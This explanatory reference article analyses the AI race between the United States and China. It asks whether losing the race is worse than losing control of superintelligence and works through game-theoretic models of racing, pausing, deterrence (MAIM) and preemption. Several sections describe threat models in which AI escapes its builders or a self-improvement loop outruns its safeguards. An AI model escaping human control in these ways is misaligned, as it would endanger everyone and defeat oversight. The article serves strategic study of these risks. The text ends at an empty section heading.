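# Losing an AI race compared with losing control of superintelligence

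## Two ways to lose an AI race

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important fields, including science, weapons design, hacking and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies openly aim to, and many people in American politics describe the effort as a race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. It is less clear whether China is racing too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little sign of it in China's public conduct, but warn that enough American talk of a race could push Beijing into one.

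A state in an AI race can lose in two ways. Its rival may finish first, with an AI that obeys the rival, or someone, quite possibly the state itself, may build an AI that obeys nobody. The two are easy to confuse because either would leave the state facing a power it could not resist. But a government that thinks the second loss would be far worse has much more reason to hold back than one that thinks they would be about equally bad.

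### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as performance far above the human level in virtually all economically relevant domains, but acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For rivalry between states, only the strategic fields matter. A system that outclassed every weapons laboratory and intelligence service would matter just as much if it performed poorly in unrelated fields.

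The route to winning the race that most tempts and most worries strategists is the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster overall, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a small lead could grow into one that no rival could close. People would also supervise least at this stage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that starting a recursion at full speed is the fastest way to win the race, but that it is also highly likely to lead to a loss of control.

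An AI is aligned to a state if it reliably does what that state's rulers intend. Many authors use "aligned" differently, for an AI that shares human values or serves humanity at large. In the narrower sense, an AI can be aligned even if the rulers' intentions are bad, so a superintelligence aligned to an enemy would still be worrying. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

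Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways it could happen. Armies and companies might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back, somebody might deliberately release a dangerous system, or a recursion might outrun its safeguards. In any of these cases, an AI could harm people without hating them if it pursued a goal that used up things they need, much as a dam builder floods an anthill. Experts disagree a good deal about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some have in mind a humanity pushed to the margins, and others its extinction.

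The remaining term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can stop its holder from getting its way. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, sets the threshold at complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state whose AI gave it far better drones and cyberweapons could push its rivals around, but it could not dictate to them while they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To do that, it would need something more, such as a way to find every hidden missile launcher or shoot down every warhead. Many analysts, including Patell and Guest, doubt that even superintelligence could provide this. But Patell and Guest point out that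 foreign governments may act on the fear of such an advantage whether or not it is possible. The worst version of that fear, which they call "trampling", is that the winner uses its advantage to end another country's existence.

### Three outcomes and two governments

For any one state, the race has three possible outcomes. Victory means the state wins with an AI it controls, defeat means its rival does the same, and disaster means whoever built the AI loses control of it. Roussel and colleagues use the same three outcomes in their model of the race, calling them "safe win", "safe loss" and "catastrophe".

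Defeat can be mild or severe. In the mild version described by Roussel and colleagues, the loser misses out on supremacy but stays safe and may share in some of the benefits. Subordination, in which a state can no longer resist its rival's decisions, is much more severe, and trampling is worse still. A victory for Washington would be a defeat for Beijing, and vice versa. Disaster is the only outcome that both would count the same way. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who called this condition "survival interdependence," meaning that one state's survival increasingly depends on what the others do.

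Suppose that two governments consult the same experts and accept the same odds. The figures are invented.

| | Victory | Defeat | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state races | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The state holds back | 25% | 70% | 5% |

Holding back makes disaster much less likely but defeat much more likely, so the choice depends on how much worse than defeat a government considers disaster. Suppose two governments both score victory at 100 and defeat at 0. The first regards defeat as a calamity and disaster as only somewhat worse, so it scores disaster at −50. For this government, racing has an expected value of 40 (half of 100, less a fifth of 50) and holding back has one of 22.5, so it races. The second government scores disaster at −1,000, because disaster could kill everyone and defeat would not. Its expected value is −150 for racing and −25 for holding back, so it holds back.

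These two governments agree on every probability and rank the outcomes in the same order, with victory best and disaster worst. They differ only in how far disaster lies below defeat. With these odds, racing is the better choice only if disaster scores above about −167. (The next section gives the general rule.) A third government might think it better to perish than to live under the rival, and so rank disaster above defeat. It would race, because racing makes victory and disaster more likely and defeat, its worst outcome, less likely.

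Real governments will not agree on the probabilities. Gunitsky lists some estimates of the danger from AI that circulated in September 2026: 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He warns against reading them like lottery odds. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate odds, so the estimates express degrees of personal confidence. Roussel and colleagues also had to guess when they put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15%. Their guess is defensible, since in the surveys they cite, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

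Much of the public disagreement about AI strategy is about probabilities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' views into three camps. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, while believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect the AI to escape its builders. These two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. The third camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the world order, in which case there is no such race to lose. Better research on AI could in principle settle the dispute about control, but not the question of how much a government should mind being ruled from Beijing or Washington.

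### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known strategy for this situation relies on both fears. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and they would have the means. They could begin with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Expecting this treatment from the others should deter each state from racing for dominance. This proposed regime is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best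 Option*, a reply to critics, that MAIM rests on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues rightly say that survival is at stake in both cases, but a rival's dominance threatens the survival of a state, while loss of control may threaten the survival of everyone. A state can end without its people dying, as East Germany did in 1990. The difference hardly matters for MAIM, because either fear gives a government a reason to sabotage its rival's project, and the government need not decide which one motivates it.

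The two fears call for different reassurances. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not trample them even if it could. If it succeeded, China would have less reason to fear losing the race, but an American accident would be just as likely. Proof that the American project was technically safe would make an accident look less likely, but it would also make a superintelligence that reliably obeyed Washington look more likely. Allies have less reason than China to fear American domination, yet Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned if a friendly state began a recursion, because a loss of control would affect them too.

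A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to stop its own project as well as its rival's, since an AI that escapes from a domestic laboratory is no safer than one that escapes from a foreign one, but a government that fears losing the race has reason to speed its own project up. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. They compare this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere.

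### The argument for restraint

The case that a state should hold back out of plain self-interest, with no appeal to the good of humanity, has four steps:

1. Racing raises the chance of disaster.
2. Disaster is worse than defeat.
3. The difference between them is large enough to outweigh the better chance of victory that racing brings.
4. So a state should hold back.

Roussel and colleagues defend an argument of this type. In their model, pausing becomes each state's best choice once its government fears losing control enough relative to what it would gain by winning.

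The first premise has good support. Rendall and colleagues observe that a powerful AI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety. A race leaves less time to work out how to control the system, and draws money and researchers away from that work. It encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two sides to share what they learn about safety and for the public to debate the risks. It also favours the least careful competitor, who may win by skipping precautions that others take.

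The main objection is that a lead can improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to gain a lead, which would give it time to work on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan rests on two big assumptions, that China would not attack in the meantime and that Washington would care enough about safety to use its lead for it. The objection also assumes that the lead is comfortable. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the two sides are nearly level. So premise 1 looks sound for a close race, but shakier for a state that is far ahead and would really slow down when it mattered.

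Another limit is that a state that holds back removes only its own contribution to the danger, not its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who each choose when to deploy, and it assigns the same penalty for a misaligned AI to the one who waits as to the one who goes first. If that is right, fear of disaster may do little to restrain a state whose rival is certain to press on. The section after the one on the formula for premise 3 covers this problem.

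The four steps also leave out the risk that racing leads to war. Rendall and colleagues count this as a separate danger, because a state that expects to lose might attack while it still can, and because the two powers already have a flashpoint in Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Including the risk of war would generally strengthen the case for restraint, but it wouldn't show how defeat compares with disaster.

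Premise 2 seems obvious to many people, but it needs the most examination. It depends on what defeat and loss of control would each take away, whether a rival's AI might make even the losers rich, whether a victor could rule tolerably and for how long, and whether anyone could reasonably prefer extinction to submission. The same questions bear on premise 3, because the milder defeat would be, the less a state would lose by risking it. The fears that governments and the public express are evidence of whether those who make the choice accept premises 2 and 3. Proposals to make defeat milder, such as a promise that the winner will share its gains, would bear directly on premise 3 by reducing what a state could gain from gambling on victory.

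## How the ranking of outcomes decides whether a state races

Premise 3 of the argument for restraint compares how much worse disaster is than defeat with how much worse defeat is than victory. This comparison can be written algebraically as an exact condition. The condition and its worked figures are this reference's own calculation, although some of the published models contain something close to it.

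### The basic condition

A state that races instead of holding back gets a better chance of victory and a worse chance of disaster, both at the expense of defeat. Each percentage point that moves from defeat to victory gains the state the difference in value between those two outcomes. Each point that moves from defeat to disaster costs it the difference between defeat and disaster. Holding back is therefore better when

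added chance of disaster × (defeat − disaster) > added chance of victory × (victory − defeat)

where the names of the outcomes stand for how highly the government values them. The loss ratio is (defeat − disaster) / (victory − defeat). Rearranged, the rule is that a state should hold back when its loss ratio exceeds the added chance of victory divided by the added chance of disaster. In the invented example of the last section, that threshold was 25/15, or about 1.67, which is where the break-even score of −167 came from.

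The starkest way to hold back is to yield, which means stopping altogether and letting the rival finish first. Let p be the chance that a racing state beats its rival if no disaster occurs, r the chance of disaster if the state races, and q the chance of disaster if it yields (q is above zero because the rival might lose control of its own AI). Racing brings victory with probability p(1 − r), defeat with probability (1 − p)(1 − r) and disaster with probability r. Yielding brings defeat with probability 1 − q and disaster with probability q. So racing adds p(1 − r) to the chance of victory and r − q to the chance of disaster. As long as r is greater than q, yielding is better when

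loss ratio > p(1 − r) / (r − q)

Suppose the two sides are equally strong, so p is 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 30% if the state races and 10% if it yields. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 1.75. On a scale from 0 for disaster to 100 for victory, yielding makes sense only if the state rates defeat above about 64.

A government could find its own loss ratio by imagining that it faces certain defeat but can choose a gamble between victory and disaster instead. Its loss ratio is about 1.75 if it would need at least a 64% chance of victory to take the gamble, and 99 if it would need at least a 99% chance.

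The threshold moves a good deal with the odds:

| Chance of beating the rival (p) | Risk if racing (r) | Risk if yielding (q) | Loss ratio needed to yield | Score defeat must exceed (disaster 0, victory 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.75 | 64 |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 3.15 | 76 |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.35 | 26 |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | 7.0 | 88 |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 11.9 | 92 |

A state that will probably lose anyway has little reason to gamble, so it should yield even if it thinks defeat quite bad. The fourth row is less obvious. Racing is exactly as dangerous there as in the first row, but yielding removes only 5 points of risk instead of 20, and the threshold quadruples. What counts is the risk that a state adds by racing, not the total. (If it adds none, no loss ratio is high enough, which is the subject of the next section.)

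If a government considers defeat as bad as disaster, the loss ratio is zero and the state races whenever r is below 100%. Even when r is 99%, racing offers a small chance of victory, while yielding offers only outcomes that the government considers equally terrible. A politician who sincerely believes that losing the race would be the end of everything should therefore not be swayed by warnings about loss of control, unless they show that racing makes disaster certain.

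A government can also end up racing because it leaves disaster out of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for disaster, so any state that slows down while its rival presses on becomes less secure, and both cut safety to the minimum. The paper justifies this by describing domination by an opponent as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one. That may well be how some governments think, but it doesn't show that a government that included disaster in its calculation would still race.

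Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does include disaster and arrives at the same rule as the one above. Gan divides what a state has at stake into the value of surviving and the additional value of strategic control. A defeated state keeps only the first, so the loss ratio is the value of survival divided by the value of control. In Gan's illustration, survival is worth 1 and control 4, giving a loss ratio of 0.25. Two equal rivals face a 40% risk of catastrophe if both race and 20% if only one does, so the threshold for yielding is 1.5, leaving aside development costs. A state with these values races, and with control still worth 4, it would yield only if survival were worth more than 6. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of 1 and 4, and the same is true of every number anyone has put on these outcomes.

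### Enmity and cutting corners

States also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models that choice, and much later work builds on it. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

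This model assigns victory a value of 1, disaster 0, and defeat 1 minus "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. The loss ratio equals (1 − enmity) / enmity, so an enmity of 1 gives a loss ratio of 0, an enmity of 0.5 gives 1, and the threshold of 1.75 in the example above corresponds to an enmity of about 0.36. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that hate each other so much that they prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave that case out.

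How safe will the leading team be if everyone knows everyone's capability? Take two teams, and multiply the leader's lead by the weight of skill, meaning how much capability counts for compared with corner-cutting. Call the result the effective lead. The team that is behind can win only if it sets its safety lower than the leader's by more than the effective lead. Winning would then be worth just under

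leader's safety − effective lead

to it, because it gets a prize of 1 with a probability equal to its own safety. If it lets the leader win, it gets

leader's safety × (1 − enmity)

It leaves the leader alone as long as the second quantity is at least as large as the first, which simplifies to the condition that the leader's safety is no more than the effective lead divided by enmity. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning. So its safety is the smaller of 1 and

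(weight of skill × capability lead) / enmity

This matches the paper's expression, in which the weight of skill is the upper limit of the range that the teams' capabilities are drawn from.

If the effective lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.4. The leader chooses complete safety only when enmity is 0.2 or below. The teams' skills and technology are the same in all these cases, which differ only in how much the teams mind losing.

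Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation shows that the laggard's enmity is what limits the leader's safety, because the laggard decides whether to undercut the leader. If the United States were ahead, then in this model Chinese dread of an American victory would make the American project less safe, even if Washington were relaxed about a Chinese one. The reverse would hold if China were ahead.

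If the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety at any enmity above zero. This is hard to believe, since it means that even near-friends would accept certain disaster. It happens because the higher score is assumed to always win, however small the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this assumption with a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. As a race becomes perfectly decisive, their model converges on the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. In less decisive races, neglecting safety brings less advantage, and states mostly choose to be safer. Higher enmity never makes them safer in either model.

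Extra competitors usually make things worse, and so, surprisingly, does extra information. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, weight of skill 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, weight of skill 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
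| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, weight of skill 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With more teams, each has less chance of winning by being careful, so each is more willing to take risks. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. More recent work on companies fits the general rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

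Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, although states can hardly choose it. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races (see the third row). When capabilities are public, rivals who learn they are close together cut corners drastically, but rivals who learn they are far apart cut fewer, and in less decisive races this second effect matters more.

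Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If Washington had known the real figures, it might not have hurried. The researchers chose this case to fit the model, so it does not test the model.

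Enmity also matters when the race lasts for some time and the trailing state may catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is not too far behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for the advantage.

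### The choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with the cruder choice that governments actually argue about. Each of two states either pauses, which in the model means developing superintelligence slowly enough to be completely safe, or races, which is 85% safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and catastrophe is worth −C. A state's expected value is

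P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [t(1 − W) − (1 − t)C]

where s is its own safety and t is its rival's. The risk of catastrophe comes only from the winner's AI.

The three values in Roussel and colleagues' model translate exactly into an enmity of W / (1 + C) in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because stretching or shifting a scale of value changes no decision. Roussel and colleagues stress that C can be greater than 1, making disaster worse than victory is good, and present this as a difference from the older model. But that model already allowed for this, since a very large C is equivalent to a very small enmity. Roussel and colleagues' new contribution is to combine an all-or-nothing choice with an element of luck in who wins.

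The luck depends on a quantity they call technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formula one side always develops it, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. A high σ has the same effect as low decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. With σ at 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has an 82% chance of finishing first. The odds for equally capable states are as follows.

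| The rival | The state | Victory | Defeat | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Pauses | Races | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Pauses | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, a state that races raises its chance of victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. Under the basic condition, the state should pause if its loss ratio is at least 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival races. It lowers the state's chance of victory by 24.3 points but the chance of disaster by only 2.7 points, because the rival will probably win and its AI is just as likely to escape. A state should pause on its own only if its loss ratio is at least about 8.9.

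For states of any strength, Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for C. Let B stand for (1 − s)/σ, with s at 0.85, and R for the rival's chance of winning when both sides do the same thing. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × R − 1

and it pauses against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × R − 1

The loss ratio in their terms is (1 − W + C)/W. Expressed as loss ratios, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9 for every W above zero. A smaller winner's advantage helps because it raises a state's loss ratio, as discussed in a later section.

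The thresholds mark out four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, and nothing else is stable. For equal rivals this happens when their loss ratios are below 1.6.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if the other does, and race if the other does. For equal rivals this covers loss ratios from 1.6 to 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony.** Pausing is each state's best choice, and a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. Equal rivals need loss ratios above 8.9.
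- **Subversion.** The state that is ahead pauses, and the one that is behind races to overtake it. This can't happen between equals who share the same values.

In the Trust situation, the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes this situation when it calls the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Under the odds in the table, a government with a loss ratio of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 48% with a loss ratio of 3 and 20% with a loss ratio of 5, so a government that fears disaster more needs less assurance.

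A clear lead changes which game the states are in. Suppose one state would win nine times out of ten if both did the same thing. The formulas then give Preemption for loss ratios below about 1.0, Subversion from there to 3.7, and Safe Harmony above that. Trust never occurs, because above 1.0 the leader pauses whatever its rival does, so whether both pause depends on the laggard. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a lead gives a state time to be careful, although the laggard may use the same time to catch up.

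These thresholds depend on guesses that nobody can check, so they should not be read as estimates for the United States and China. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 for pausing together and from 8.9 to about 2.2 for pausing alone, since racing gains less when luck plays a larger part. If racing is only 70% safe, the threshold for pausing together falls to 0.6, but the one for pausing alone rises to 21, because in this model skipping more precautions also makes a state faster. A more reckless race therefore gives both sides more reason to pause together but less reason to pause alone. The large gap between the two thresholds remains under all of these changes, because a state that stops alone gives up most of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger.

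### When a pause means that nobody builds

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause only slows development, and somebody still builds superintelligence safely while somebody else loses the race. Many supporters of a moratorium instead want nobody to build it until people know how to control it, or perhaps ever. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models this kind of pause. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both score 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster.

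A state whose rival has stopped faces no threat of defeat, whether it builds or not. The badness of defeat therefore drops out, and the state compares victory and disaster with the present. It should leave things alone if the probability of disaster exceeds

victory / (victory + cost of disaster)

If disaster is as bad as victory is good, that probability is 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post uses these figures to argue against the commentator Hunter Ash, who claimed that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

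The reply works only if the state is sure its rival has stopped. If the rival is building in secret, a state that waits will be defeated, so how much it minds defeat matters again. Suppose victory is worth 1, disaster is worth −10, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it. If defeat is worth −1, the state should stop as long as it is at least 40% sure that its rival has stopped too. If defeat is worth −5, it needs to be at least 67% sure. (These thresholds come from applying the post's assumptions to a state that is unsure what its rival is doing.) So Ash is right that a bad enough defeat can make an agreement unattractive, but the remedy may be better inspection rather than a higher estimate of doom.

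In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) place the dividing line elsewhere. Their two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and exactly one will finish first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that cost is smaller than what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. This gain is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If the cost is larger than the gain, both countries can settle on the normal pace, provided each expects the other to do so. The gap between first and second place does matter in this model, because one country still finishes first even if neither accelerates.

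These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma for a government depends on how it values each outcome, how likely it thinks each one is, and what it expects to happen during a pause. So Washington could face a prisoner's dilemma while Beijing faces a problem of trust.

### Repeated choices, differing beliefs and domestic politics

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Roussel and their colleagues all treat the race as a single decision. Real governments decide repeatedly and can respond to each other's choices. Abraham and colleagues also tried a version with many rounds, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival ever accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely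 to arrive in any given round, because the rival would then expect to face the punishment for more rounds. If that is right, restraint is easiest to arrange while AGI still seems far off, and gets harder as both sides approach it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rivals who can adjust their speed at every moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced rival is ahead of that knowledge, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone). At middling risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high risk the rivals can't go on racing forever. This resembles the sequence of Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, although the two models work quite differently.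 Their similar results make the pattern more believable than any one set of thresholds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to restraint in these longer games. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to deter it. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start would need less than six after two years. In this example, voluntary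 cooperation can last only about 19 months unless monitoring gets cheaper or the sides share more safety work.

In Gan's model, fear of disaster can also undermine an agreement. The agreement depends on each side's threat to resume racing if it catches the other cheating. A state with a very high loss ratio would rather yield than resume a dangerous race, so its threat will not deter a rival that knows this.

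There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such contests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players took more risks when they were behind. But the players endangered only themselves, and the finding came from exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence about a race in which everyone shares the disaster.

Most of these models also assume that both sides agree about the odds. Suppose that Washington and Beijing each put their own chance of winning at 70%, so at least one of them is wrong. With the risks at 30% and 10% as before, the loss ratio each needs in order to yield rises from 1.75 to 2.45. Two governments with a loss ratio of 2 would therefore both race, though both would have yielded if they had thought the sides were equal. Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both say they have yet to model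 differing beliefs.

The two sides may also differ in values. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that democracies mind disaster more than autocracies do, on the grounds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy that faces an autocracy then lowers its safety in response to its rival's carelessness. The mechanism is sound, but the assumption is doubtful for superintelligence. A government can accept heavy casualties among its soldiers and still fear losing control of an AI that would overthrow its leaders.

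Finally, the people who make a state's decisions may have different interests from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration is also playing a game against the other party, on a four-year cycle, and that short-term moves in that game may contradict the country's long-term interests. An official who expects voters to punish a visible defeat next year, but not a small increase in the risk of catastrophe, has a lower loss ratio than the public does. Leaders may also have personal stakes. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that for an ageing decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly might mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, and that a victor's political enemies would probably fare worst of all. A leader who thought this way would see much to gain from victory and little to hope for in defeat,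 and would race at odds that most of the country would reject.

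## Whether a disaster that everyone shares can deter a state

Fear of disaster restrains a state only if racing makes disaster more likely. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026) that racing does not raise the risk once a race is under way. He reasons that a runaway AI would harm both sides whichever of them built it, so a state gains no protection by letting its rival go first. If Tan is right, a government could think disaster a thousand times worse than defeat and still have no reason to wait.

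### How the cost of disaster drops out

In Tan's game, two rivals compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π the probability that it is aligned, and I the leader's investment. If the AGI is aligned, the follower gets a share S of its value. If it isn't, each side suffers a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

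follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A state that is choosing between leading and following subtracts one line from the other, and the cost disappears. Leading is better whenever V exceeds the preemption threshold:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan also works out when deployment would be worthwhile for its own sake, meaning that the leader's payoff is above zero. For that, V must exceed the survival threshold, which does depend on D:

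(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the investment is 1, the probability of alignment is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |

Tan calls the gap between the thresholds the "suicide region". Take an AGI worth 3 and a disaster that costs 10. The leader can expect to lose 0.6 and the follower 2, so each side would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If disaster costs 100, the expected losses are 18.6 and 20, and leading is still better by 1.4. Making the disaster worse only adds to the cases in which both sides deploy against their own interests. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds the wrong way round, which would make the gap negative, but his conclusion that it widens is correct.)

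Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm of nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, his nuclear threshold is 3.75 or 26.25, equal to the survival threshold above. Hunter Ash, to whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies, similarly argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that on the pessimists' own view, making an AGI and "firing" it are the same act.

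In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that states race because they see certain defeat as the worse outcome. His equations don't depend on this assumption. When the follower gets nothing, defeat scores zero, the same as a world without AGI, and disaster scores far lower. Adding a penalty for defeat lowers the preemption threshold by the same amount, so a penalty of 1 would reduce it from 1.25 to 0.25. The result of this game therefore depends on how much a state minds defeat, but not on how much worse it considers disaster.

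Other economists have found something like the suicide region in a different way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies and finds that once the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So it seems quite possible for rational competitors to race towards something they all expect to regret. It is less clear that the size of the disaster makes no difference.

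### What happens if a state waits

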